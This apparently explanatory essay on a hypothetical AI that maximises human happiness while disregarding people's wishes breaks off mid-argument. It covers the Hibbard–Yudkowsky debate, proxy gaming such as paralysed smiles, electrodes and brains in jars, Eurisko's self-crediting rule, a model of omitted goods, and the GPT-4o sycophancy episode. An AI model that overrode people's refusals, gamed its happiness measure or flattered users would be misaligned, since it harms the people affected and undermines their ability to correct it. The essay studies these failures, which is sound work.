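# An AI that seeks human happiness but disregards human wishes

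## The proposal to build an AI that values human happiness, and the first objections

A happiness optimiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal is human happiness and which gives no independent weight to what people say they want. The idea goes back to proposals that Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made between 2001 and 2006, and to objections that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Lee Powell and others sent him on public mailing lists. Hibbard thought that concern for human happiness was the safest motive anyone could give a very powerful machine, and he did not want people to be overruled. The debate was about what that motive would leave out.

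An AI's objective is the quantity it acts to make as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, the framework Hibbard used, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. Its objective is usually a discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward in one period and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With one reward a year and γ at 0.9, happiness twenty years away counts about 12 percent as much as happiness today. With γ at 0.99 it counts about 82 percent. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task, including changing the world.

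Happiness can mean felt happiness, which is how pleasant a person's experience is from moment to moment, or life satisfaction, which is the person's own judgement of how well their life is going. Both differ from an expressed wish, which is what a person says they want, orders, refuses or votes for, whether or not it would make them happier.

An eighty-year-old widow lives alone in the house where she raised her children, and she is often lonely. Her children want her to move to a flat near them, but she refuses. Suppose they are right that within a year of moving she would enjoy her days more and would say that her life was going better. The move would then increase both kinds of happiness, but it would go against her expressed wish. Many families would keep trying to persuade her, but few would move her without her consent.

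### Love in place of laws

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) argued that rules are a weak way to make a machine safe. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to harm human beings and require it to obey them unless obedience would cause harm. Hibbard objected that laws are inevitably ambiguous, and he disliked the prospect of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed to make the machine safe through its values instead, since any learning system needs values that mark some results as good and others as bad. He thought the machine should want people to be happy and prosper, "which is the emotion we call love".

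Under the proposal, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned permanently into more complex machines as the source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The complex machines could also learn to predict future happiness, as investors' programs predict prices, and use those predictions as reward too.

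Replacing Asimov's laws with love removed the duty to obey, the part of his scheme that gave human orders some force of their own. Hibbard warned against reducing the new value to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine might then earn reward by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He offered as a better model a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where they need it. He also considered what would happen if a loving machine wanted company but people wanted to be alone. He proposed rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract them without forcing itself on them. This is the one provision in which the reward depends on what people want as well as on how happy they are, and Hibbard left it out of his later specification.

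### The euphoria drug and the mannequins

By 2003 Hibbard was in dispute with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that would stay benevolent as it grew more capable. Hibbard thought that the institute's guidelines left their main value words undefined, and that wealthy organisations would define them to suit themselves. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) proposed starting instead with simple measures of human happiness, which the machine would elaborate as it learned. He wrote that a baby at first responds to warmth, milk and smiles, and that its love for its mother grows from these.

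Durant Schoon, another participant, asked why the elaboration should go the right way. A machine that followed its values to the letter might send out "nano-serotonin-reuptake-inhibiting-bliss-bots", tiny devices that alter people's brain chemistry to keep them content. Schoon also said he saw happiness as a signal that a person has reached a goal, not as a goal in itself. Hibbard accepted this in his reply of 16 May, and said that happiness is the signal in the human brain, while the AI values observing that signal. He added that drugs bring happiness only in the short term, and that an intelligent AI would learn this.

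That reply applies to the drugs people have known so far. A high γ steers a system away from a pleasure that fades and leaves misery behind, but not away from one that lasts. The picture of the two brains also makes Schoon's worry harder to dismiss, because an AI that values the signal gains as much by producing it directly as by helping the person reach the goal.

Yudkowsky, who doubted that governments could regulate AI sensibly, challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable rule that would help. Hibbard drafted one on 29 May. It required any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, to have "human happiness" as its only initial source of reward, and experts in human behaviour to train the algorithm that recognised happiness. Yudkowsky replied the same day that "euphoride", a euphoria drug, would satisfy this requirement, as would "quintillions of tiny little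 micromachined mannequins" with the right expressions. He added that the design would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the physical power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the resulting fight.

Hibbard replied on 30 May that Yudkowsky had described a stimulus-response loop, not an intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, builds a model of the world, in which human happiness would mean a loving family life, food and shelter, exercise, freedom, meaningful work and friends, and unhappiness would mean things like loneliness, hunger, lack of freedom and drug addiction. He gave himself as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value that moved him, yet it never made him think he should drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

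The example is a good one, but it is about a man who already loves his wife. Hibbard had told Schoon that, for the AI, elaborating simple values is "the same as the creation of subgoals". A subgoal is a means, and a capable planner drops a means when it finds a quicker way to the end. The AI would pursue freedom and friendship only while they remained the best route to whatever it counted as happiness. Hibbard pointed out in reply that Yudkowsky's argument works against any value defined in terms of things a machine can observe, and that a goal without such a definition leaves every designer free to interpret it as he likes.

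### Six conditions for a safer version

In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard replaced the fixed recogniser with two layers of processes that would keep learning. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would earn reward when the humans it currently recognised agreed with it. The second would learn how to act, and would earn reward when people were happy by the standard the first had learned. He wanted long-term happiness to weigh heavily and unhappiness to weigh more than happiness. He also suggested continuing to count people after they died, at the lowest possible happiness value, so that the machine could not gain reward from the deaths of unhappy people.

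In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) then chose life satisfaction over immediate pleasure. He considered a complex formula for well-being but decided that the measure "that best values human freedom" was to let each person express their own well-being in their happiness. This is the freedom to judge one's own life. The widow could report how she was getting on in the new flat, but could not decide whether to move there. To divide effort among people, Hibbard borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their own place in society would arrange it to favour the worst off. Hibbard concluded that machines should raise the happiness of the least happy. He noticed that a single inconsolable person could then take up all the available help, and hoped that a superintelligence would be able to console everyone.

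The quarrel with Yudkowsky resumed in June 2006, when he circulated a draft chapter on the risks of AI. The chapter quoted the 2001 column and asked whether an AI built that way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. On 5 June, Hibbard (2006) complained in *Re: Two draft papers* that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with a primitive neural network, assumed an incompetent implementation and ignored his newer work. Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that he saw no relevant difference between the old proposal and the new one. He argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they do not count, and that by the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it.

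Hibbard's next message asked for a fairer target. If Yudkowsky believed that reinforcement learning could produce an intelligent machine but never a friendly one, Hibbard wrote on 7 June, he should show the failure in a superintelligence that met six conditions:

1. It recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as humans evolve, perhaps into superintelligences themselves.
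2. It values people after death at the maximally unhappy value, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people.
3. It combines the happiness of many people in a way, "such as by averaging", that gives it no motive simply to increase or decrease their number.
4. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on helping unhappy people.
5. It develops models of all humans and of what produces long-term happiness in each of them.
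6. It develops models of how humans interact and of how those interactions affect the happiness of each.

The second and third conditions work together. On a scale from 0 to 10, two people at 8 and 2 have an average of 5. If the unhappier one dies and drops out of the count, the average rises to 8, which is the danger Hibbard had pointed out in 2001. If she stays in the count at 0, it falls to 4, and the motive to kill her is gone. (Everyone who is born also dies, so the second condition bears on births as well.)

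The fear of a machine that kills people for the sake of their happiness predated all of Hibbard's proposals. In September 2000 a contributor to another mailing list recalled a science fiction book in which robots, ordered to make humans happy, conclude from people's complaints that life itself is the problem and decide to kill everyone. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, commented that the story showed why a superintelligence "needs a grain of common sense". Six years later, Hibbard was relying on the machine's good sense, and Yudkowsky asked how the machine would acquire it.

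In his message of 12 June, Yudkowsky called the six conditions "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and returned to the first step instead of answering them one by one. He granted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling human, but he doubted that it would sort the two into good and bad examples as its designers hoped, since pictures don't come labelled that way. His later post *Magical Categories*, which opens with Hibbard's 2001 passage, takes up this argument again. On 15 June Hibbard answered that people agree on their categories well enough to understand one another, that nobody mistakes a molecular smiley face for a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn the same categories. He did accept a change to the first condition, so that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do" instead of recognising humans and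 their emotions as accurately as people do.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, the web page where Hibbard assembled the exchange, he complained more bluntly that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. No one in the messages he collected there asks what the six conditions would mean for reproduction, and the conditions don't mention what people ask for or refuse.

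### What people say they want

Robin Lee Powell replied to the six conditions on the day Hibbard posted them, writing on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and its consequences. He asked whether Hibbard had read *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel about an all-powerful computer, and said the scheme would immediately fail because a machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard pointed him to the 2005 paper and its preference for life satisfaction over immediate pleasure. Powell read every paragraph in it that contained the word "happiness" and was unimpressed. He said a machine could keep the pleasure centres switched on for life, or do the same with the "satisfaction centers" or anything else Hibbard named.

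In his message of 8 June, Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise someone in that state as having long-term life satisfaction. They recognise it in people who are active, have love and meaningful work in their lives, and share intelligent conversation. The AI would recognise it as they do and keep that recognition up to date. Hibbard added that Powell would clearly never switch on anyone's pleasure centres permanently. Under the first, fifth and sixth conditions, the AI would recognise happiness and understand its causes as well as Powell did, so Hibbard asked why it would do something to people that Powell could plainly see they would not want.

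Powell answered, "Because *I* care about what people say they want." Hibbard's AI would pursue only what made them happy. Powell had a complex moral system, and no amount of patching would make the AI's single instruction an adequate substitute for it.

Hibbard's question conflated knowing what people would not want with having a reason not to do it. His conditions give the AI an accurate picture of people, which presumably includes what they would not want, but they do not give it that reason. Powell names the missing reason in his reply, and the AI would lack it even if it understood happiness perfectly. Yudkowsky predicted that the AI would pursue something other than human happiness, whereas Powell would object even to an AI that correctly pursued human happiness.

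Hibbard replied that what people say and the whole way they live are very important parts of how they express their emotions, and that the AI would read these expressions as other people do. He was open to giving it further motives, such as gratitude or guilt, but expected extreme sympathy and liking, worked out through its dealings with humans, to produce a moral system. He added that as he got older, he saw the most moral parts of himself and others as driven by concern for other people's happiness.

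The reply is stronger than it may look, because people resent coercion and an AI that cared about their happiness would take that resentment into account. It would also recognise that people usually know better than outsiders what suits them. In ordinary life, a happiness optimiser of Hibbard's kind would therefore often do as people asked. But the widow's refusal would matter only as evidence of her feelings, in this case that she is attached to the house and dreads the move. If the system allows for her dread and her anger at her children, and still predicts ten better years in the flat, her refusal gives it no further reason to leave her in the house. A system able to calm the dread directly would have even less reason to defer to her refusal.

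### What Hibbard gave up and what he kept

In the same exchange, Hibbard repudiated his 2001 statement that designers should hard-wire the recognition of humans and their emotions. He said that he would intervene if anyone wanted to build a superintelligence from that article, though he saw no chance of it. He kept reinforcement learning, which he thought critical to achieving intelligence with a feasible amount of computing, and continued to believe that collective long-term human happiness should be the basic reward for a superintelligence. He did not claim certainty for the revised design, since he thought permanent friendliness impossible to prove and "more likely" about as good as it gets.

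Hibbard's position had moved further by 2012, when he debated Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) discusses a machine that learns human values in general. Muehlhauser described a genie that is told to maximise pleasure and fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind able to enjoy itself. Hibbard replied that hedonistic utilitarianism, the doctrine that pleasure is the only good, is an inaccurate summary of human values, as any summary a person could write would be. He drew a comparison with language software, in which grammar rules written by linguists had worked poorly and statistical learning from real speech and text had worked better.

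Hibbard now included liberty among the values to be learned. Muehlhauser had mentioned *With Folded Hands*, a story about machines whose prime directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Hibbard said that those machines did not act on human values, because humans value liberty, and that a forced lobotomy neither serves nor obeys anyone. The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* that coming into existence is a harm. Hibbard said that this view did not accurately express human values, because natural selection had given people ambitions to survive and reproduce. Muehlhauser objected that some people do hold such views after reflection, and asked whether Hibbard meant only the drives that evolution had given people. Hibbard closed the dialogue without answering.

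Some groups want to subjugate or exterminate others, and Hibbard thought designers might need "semantic surgery" to remove such wishes from the values they gave the machine. He admitted that he had no proof of a solution to the technical problem, but that problem worried him less than an AI that knows exactly what its wealthy and powerful owners want and dominates everyone else on their behalf. In a mailing-list post two years later, *AI extinction risk*, Hibbard (2014) still thought the greater danger was AI's use as a tool of military and economic competition.

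An AI that learned to value liberty for its own sake would no longer be a happiness optimiser, but the 2006 version is one. Some notation shows what Powell found lacking in it. Let *A* be the set of all actions open to the system, *H* everyone's total happiness as the system measures it, and *w* everything that people have said, ordered or refused. The system picks the action *a* in *A* with the highest expected happiness given what people have said, E[*H* | *a*, *w*]. A system that treated wishes as limits would first rule out the actions that people had refused, then choose the best of the rest. Both systems take account of the widow's refusal. The happiness optimiser lowers its estimate of how content she would be in the flat, and moves her if that would still give the highest expected total happiness. The other system leaves her in her house until she agrees to go. The question is what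 an AI with the power to act on its estimates would do to people if it treated their wishes only as evidence about their happiness, and never as limits on its actions.

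## What the system measures as happiness, and what it leaves out

An AI that acts to increase happiness needs a way to measure it, and no instrument does so directly. Its designers have to choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Hibbard began with smiles, voices and body language, and later preferred life satisfaction. Designers could also use people's reports of their own mood, or their brain activity. In ordinary life, all of these rise and fall with happiness, because they usually change when a person's life gets better or worse. The widow, for example, smiles more when her grandchildren visit. A system that can produce the smile by other means has a reason to do so whenever those means take fewer resources, since it can use the rest to produce more smiles.

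In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the difficulty of writing a proxy for happiness in code. The programmer needs a function that scores possible worlds by the happiness in them, but no programming language has a built-in term for happiness. Defining it as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" doesn't solve the problem, because the programmer must then define enjoyment and human nature, and so on down to arithmetic and memory addresses. Engineers now usually train a model on examples instead, as Hibbard had proposed, but they then depend on how the model generalizes to cases it wasn't shown.

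### From smiles to electrodes

Bostrom considers the most efficient way for an AI to carry out the instruction "Make us smile". A joke makes some people smile for a few seconds, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles in the right position would make them all smile permanently. In a summary of Bostrom's book written for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, the philosopher John Danaher goes through Bostrom's examples of attempts to fix the instruction. If the programmers ask for smiles without direct interference with the facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on.

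Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, when an AI achieves its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. The paralysed faces may hide misery that a better measure of happiness would detect. The electrodes are harder to rule out because the person wearing them presumably does feel pleasure, so if the objective is felt happiness, the AI has achieved it.

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists further ways an AI could obey an order to make all people happy, including lobotomies, surgery that fixes a smile on every face, and a daily cocktail of drugs such as cocaine, nicotine and Ecstasy. He writes that a superintelligence would choose only by which method is fastest or uses the fewest resources.

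Arbital's *Happiness maximizer*, an unfinished entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, outlines how discussions of the idea tend to progress. They move from smiley faces to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness", and finally to an AI that does what its designers mean, at which point the designers are no longer specifying happiness. With each step, the task looks less simple than the phrase "just make it want people to be happy" implies.

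### What people report about themselves

Surveys often ask people to rate their mood or their life on a scale from 0 to 10. A system that counts these ratings as happiness can raise them most easily by manipulating the answers. It could reward people for every ten they give, or fill in the form for them. Designers might therefore count only private, sincere answers. The system would then have to change what people sincerely think, and it might find easier ways to do that than improving their lives.

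The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes an extreme case. An AI that maximises reported well-being could rewire people's brains so that they report the highest possible well-being whenever they sit in jars, or it could kill everyone and replace them with beings designed to be content in jars. Either might be easier than maintaining a society that caters to people's complicated desires.

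*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a related chapter, applies the same reasoning to an AI that satisfies human desires. Such an AI might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. The chapter gives two reasons why this might be easier than satisfying the desires people already have. A person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no possible world satisfies all of them, and one person's desires often conflict with another's. If everyone wanted only to lie on the ground, their desires would be consistent and compatible.

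A system might not need surgery to change sincere reports. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment that Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. Men looked at two photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenters then handed them a photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Very few noticed, and the rest readily gave reasons, such as liking the woman's smile, even when the woman they had picked looked solemn. The experiment shows that a sincere explanation can be wrong about what the person chose a few moments earlier. It does not show that people's judgements of how their lives are going could be changed as easily, because those matter far more to them than a choice between strangers' faces.

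Life satisfaction is a judgement that compares a life with some standard. Muehlhauser and Helm cite findings that the brain usually encodes value relative to a reference point, and that this point moves. If people judge whole lives in the same way, a system can raise their satisfaction either by improving their lives or by lowering the standard. Lowering the standard may be much easier than providing housing, medicine and company year after year. The widow would think better of the new flat if she remembered her house less clearly, or if she heard every day about people her age who were worse off. She would then honestly report higher satisfaction in the survey.

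Life satisfaction at least excludes a person too dazed to judge anything, but, as Powell objected, it still counts someone whose brain the system has altered to make them satisfied.

### Brain activity and the experiments on rats

A system with access to people's brains could measure pleasure there directly instead of relying on their faces and answers. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the neuroscientists J. Wayne Aldridge and Kent Berridge, who reported an emerging consensus that pleasure is not itself a sensation. Small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that would otherwise be neutral. An AI that maximised this gloss could apply it to everything people feel. It could also restructure their brains so that a single experience, such as lying still, receives all the gloss the brain can produce, and the AI would then have to supply only that experience.

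The idea that a machine could act directly on the brain's reward system comes from experiments on rats at McGill University in the 1950s. The psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner had planned to explore a midbrain system that controls sleep, as Olds recalled in a 1956 *Scientific American* article quoted on HedWeb's *James Olds* page. Researchers at Yale had just found a nearby area where stimulation made animals avoid whatever they had been doing when the current came on.

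Olds let a rat with an electrode in its brain roam an enclosure. Whenever the rat approached a particular spot, he pressed a button to deliver a weak current, about 100 microamperes, through the electrode. He more or less expected the rat to avoid the spot afterwards, but it kept coming back.

Olds and Milner then let the animals control the current. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954) reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever that gave them a brief pulse in the septal area, near the middle of the brain. The rats received nothing else for pressing. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they pressed about as often as rats do for natural rewards, so the two researchers inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

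Olds also needed to know how often a rat would operate the switch by accident. In one version of the test, the switch was a pedal placed where a rat would step on it when looking out of the box's only opening. With the current off, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. When the pedal delivered current, they stepped on it at least 200 times an hour, even in the first hour.

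Later accounts have made the story more dramatic. Yampolskiy writes that the rats lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex and died early, and that they would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. He cites a 2012 work by another author, not the original paper, for the grid and gives no source for the deaths. The original experiment showed that a small current, with no food or other benefit attached, could control much of what an animal did.

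The rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, which shows that they wanted the next pulse but not that they enjoyed it. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute desire to one set of circuits, which use the chemical dopamine, and pleasure to the hedonic hotspots. An AI that took persistent wanting as its sign of happiness could therefore produce people who constantly crave something and get little pleasure from it. To avoid this, its designers would need to choose the right circuit within the brain.

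### Changing the record instead of the person

A system can also leave people alone and tamper with its own record of how happy they are. Something similar happened in Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko wrote rules for making discoveries and rated each rule by how often it had contributed to a good result. Yampolskiy recounts that one rule earned a very high rating without discovering anything, because all it did was find highly rated rules and list itself among the rules that had proposed them.

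Many researchers expect more advanced systems to avoid this, and Yampolskiy quotes an explanation from Steve Omohundro, who studies the drives that AI systems are likely to share. Suppose a chess machine is designed to win as many games as possible and keeps count of its wins in memory. If it understands what a game is, it can predict that adding to the count will not win any games, so it leaves the count alone. Yampolskiy doubts that a system could predict the effects of changing itself so reliably, but a machine designed to win games at least has a reason to try to predict them.

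An optimiser designed to increase real happiness has no reason to falsify its records, because a false record makes nobody happier. This design would not protect people from the electrodes, however, because an electrode does change how a person feels. If the system measures felt happiness, the happiness an electrode produces is as real as that of someone enjoying dinner with friends.

### Why examples do not settle what counts

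In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that training a recogniser on examples cannot guarantee that it learns the category its designers have in mind. He imagines a training set that labels three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. The AI later becomes a superintelligence and encounters a fourth smile, more frowns and cats, galaxies, tiny factories and two molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts only the fourth smile of these fits all the training examples, but so does a rule that also accepts the molecular faces. Which rule the AI learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in some ways and not in others.

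The number of possible rules is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. Each category divides these into members and non-members, so there are 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible categories. Each labelled image rules out half of the categories that remain. Narrowing them to one would require a label for every possible image, and no collection of photographs could include them all.

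Yudkowsky also tells a story whose source he could never find. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it correctly sorts another 100 that they had held back. The army then finds that it performs no better than chance. All the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the forest photographs on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a version from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus in which the tanks appear on the sunny days, and this discrepancy is a good reason to treat the story as a parable. The reasoning is sound in both versions, because photographs held back from a biased collection have the same bias.

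Yudkowsky thinks happiness is a particularly hard category to teach because people use their other values to decide what belongs in it. When they meet a new kind of case, they work out what they think about it and adjust the category's boundary. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a famous dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder, because no one in ancient Greece survived in that condition and so nobody's judgement about such a case had shaped the labels.

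In Hibbard's 2004 revision, human agreement would keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky objects to this version too. He says the AI might mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. The machine would still have to learn a category from examples, but the category would be agreement instead of happiness.

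The counting argument shows that the examples alone don't determine the right category, but a learner can still pick the right one, since no real learner picks at random from all the categories that fit. Current language models generalise better than Yudkowsky's example might suggest. They apply words like "smile" and "happy" to unfamiliar cases much as people do, and would easily distinguish a molecular smiley face from a happy person.

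An optimiser needs a more accurate recogniser than a person sorting photographs does. Suppose the recogniser is wrong about one in every million arrangements of matter. Someone who shows it a few thousand ordinary pictures will probably never see an error, but a system that considers a billion arrangements will come across about a thousand. The system looks for the highest score using the fewest resources, so if one of those errors scores better than real happiness, it will build that arrangement instead. This leaves open whether a more intelligent system would notice the error and care about it.

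### Goods that the objective omits

Even a perfect measure of happiness would leave out other things that people value, such as freedom and novelty. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study what happens to the things a measure leaves out.

In the model, a person values several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another, and every feature has a minimum. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the features. That objective is the robot's only link to what the person wants, and the robot keeps changing the world until it can't increase the objective any further.

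Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources on a feature the objective includes, and score higher, so the world would not yet have settled.

An example with three features shows how this can happen after a promising start. A society has ten units of effort to divide among happiness, freedom and novelty. The true value of its situation is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The society starts with two units in happiness, three in freedom, three in novelty and two idle. Then an AI whose only objective is happiness takes charge.

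| Happiness, freedom, novelty | Value from happiness alone | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3 (two units idle) | 1.41 | 4.88 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 2.00 | 5.46 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 2.45 | 5.28 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 2.83 | 4.83 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the AI uses the idle units, and everyone gains. The true value reaches 5.46, just below the maximum of 5.48, which requires equal shares of all three goods. Anyone who evaluated the AI at this stage would conclude it was doing very well. After that, it can add to happiness only by taking from freedom and novelty. By the time happiness has eight units, the society is slightly worse off than before the AI arrived. At the end it has lost about a third of its original value, even though the AI's own measure has risen at every step.

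Happiness was a reasonable objective at first because it was the good the society had least of. An extra unit of happiness is worth more than an extra unit of freedom or novelty only until happiness passes three units. A proxy can therefore stop being a good guide even when what people value hasn't changed.

The loss in the example is limited because no good can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result for cases where an omitted feature can fall much further. If pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted feature has a low enough floor, the true value will drop below any given level. Diminishing returns, like those in the square roots, help create these conditions. In their own illustration, a service that recommends content could be judged on advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity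 and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of the four the service optimises, the total eventually falls below its starting point.

In the model, the robot can increase happiness even as freedom falls to its minimum. In ordinary life, confined people are usually unhappy, so a system that could not alter their brains would have to leave them a good deal of freedom to make them happy. The electrodes and the jars would let a system produce happiness without the conditions that normally produce it, so it could come much closer to the last row of the table.

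Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the AI to change any feature its objective omits. In the example, the AI would then use the two idle units and stop at 5.46. But the AI then has to hold steady many features that nobody has listed. The other is for people to keep updating the objective so that it counts whatever they currently need most. This works in the model as long as the AI is efficient, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and does not interfere when they change its objective.

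### A world that lacks only novelty

Adding more goods to an AI's objective does not necessarily make it safe. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book about superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that shares every human value except a preference for novelty. It works out the best possible day and then repeats it forever.

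A person who values novelty gets less from the thousandth identical day than from the first. For a system without that value, every repetition is worth as much as the original, so once it has found the best day, it has no reason to look for a different one. MIRI describes a similar search that ends with the solar system full of brains in vats connected to happiness machines. People would normally get bored and feel less happy, so a happiness optimiser would have to either provide some variety or remove their capacity for boredom or their memory of the day before.

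Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect this to happen. They point out that engineers skilled enough to give an AI every value but one could almost certainly stop it from acting before they had finished. They use the example to argue that a nearly complete set of values can still lead to a bad future once the AI is powerful enough to get exactly what it wants.

The example of the society with ten units of effort partly supports this. If the AI counts freedom as well as happiness and omits only novelty, it puts five units into each of the first two and none into the third. The true value is then 4.47, which is much better than the 3.16 from counting happiness alone, but still lower than the 4.88 the society had at the start. The harm from the omission depends on whether other goods can make up for it. When the values are added, extra happiness compensates for some of the missing novelty. If the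 true value were instead the product of the three square roots, having none of any one good would make the total zero. MIRI quotes a claim by Yudkowsky that is close to this second view, that a future shaped without detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Designers can also make the opposite mistake and reward something that people value only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that must pass through an intermediate step to reach a final goal worth a large reward, M. After reaching the goal, it spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designers mistakenly give a reward of M/20 for each period the agent spends at the intermediate step, it gets the most reward by staying there and never going on to the goal.

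Suppose, for illustration, that the reward M for each success is 100 and each success takes a thousand periods. Pursuing the goal then earns an average of 0.1 per period, while staying at the intermediate step earns 5. For the widow, family visits are a means to contentment. A system that received even a small reward for each visit might keep arranging them long after she wanted to be left alone.

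### Systems trained on approval

Feeds that people use every day rank posts and videos by a proxy, engagement, which companies can measure from clicks and viewing time. Engagement differs from what users and societies value, such as truthfulness or time well spent, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this gap contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation.

A clearer case came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, OpenAI said that it had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that the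 changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured more agreeable answers.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test that specifically measured sycophancy, and it went ahead.

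In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues compared 11 leading models with human respondents. The models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would reward it for making users' conflicts harder to settle.

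None of these systems optimised for happiness. The ratings recorded approval of a single answer, which may have little to do with felt happiness or life satisfaction, and a person can approve of an answer that leaves them angrier. A model trained on approval also does not necessarily have approval as its final goal. In both this episode and the omitted-goods model, a measure improved while something it did not count got worse. OpenAI could at least correct the mistake. Users complained within days, the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and GPT-4o could not prevent the withdrawal.

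## Whether a more intelligent system would see that people did not want this

OpenAI's users had to tell the company that they disliked the flattery. A superintelligence could presumably work this out for itself, which is why Hibbard found the molecular smiley faces absurd. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore turned Hibbard's complaint into a general argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He considered an AI that forces everyone onto a drip of pleasure-inducing chemicals because its programmers told it to maximise human happiness, and argued that such a machine would be too incoherent to be dangerous. If he is right, a happiness optimiser intelligent enough to be powerful would also be too intelligent to do this kind of harm.

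### The argument that the scenario contradicts itself

Loosemore's argument has five steps:

1. The AI is so intelligent that nobody can stop it.
2. An AI that intelligent knows its own reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have blurred edges, new information can overturn its beliefs, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short.
3. When it concludes that it should force bliss on people, it has overwhelming evidence of a mistake, because people are protesting and its programmers say they never meant this.
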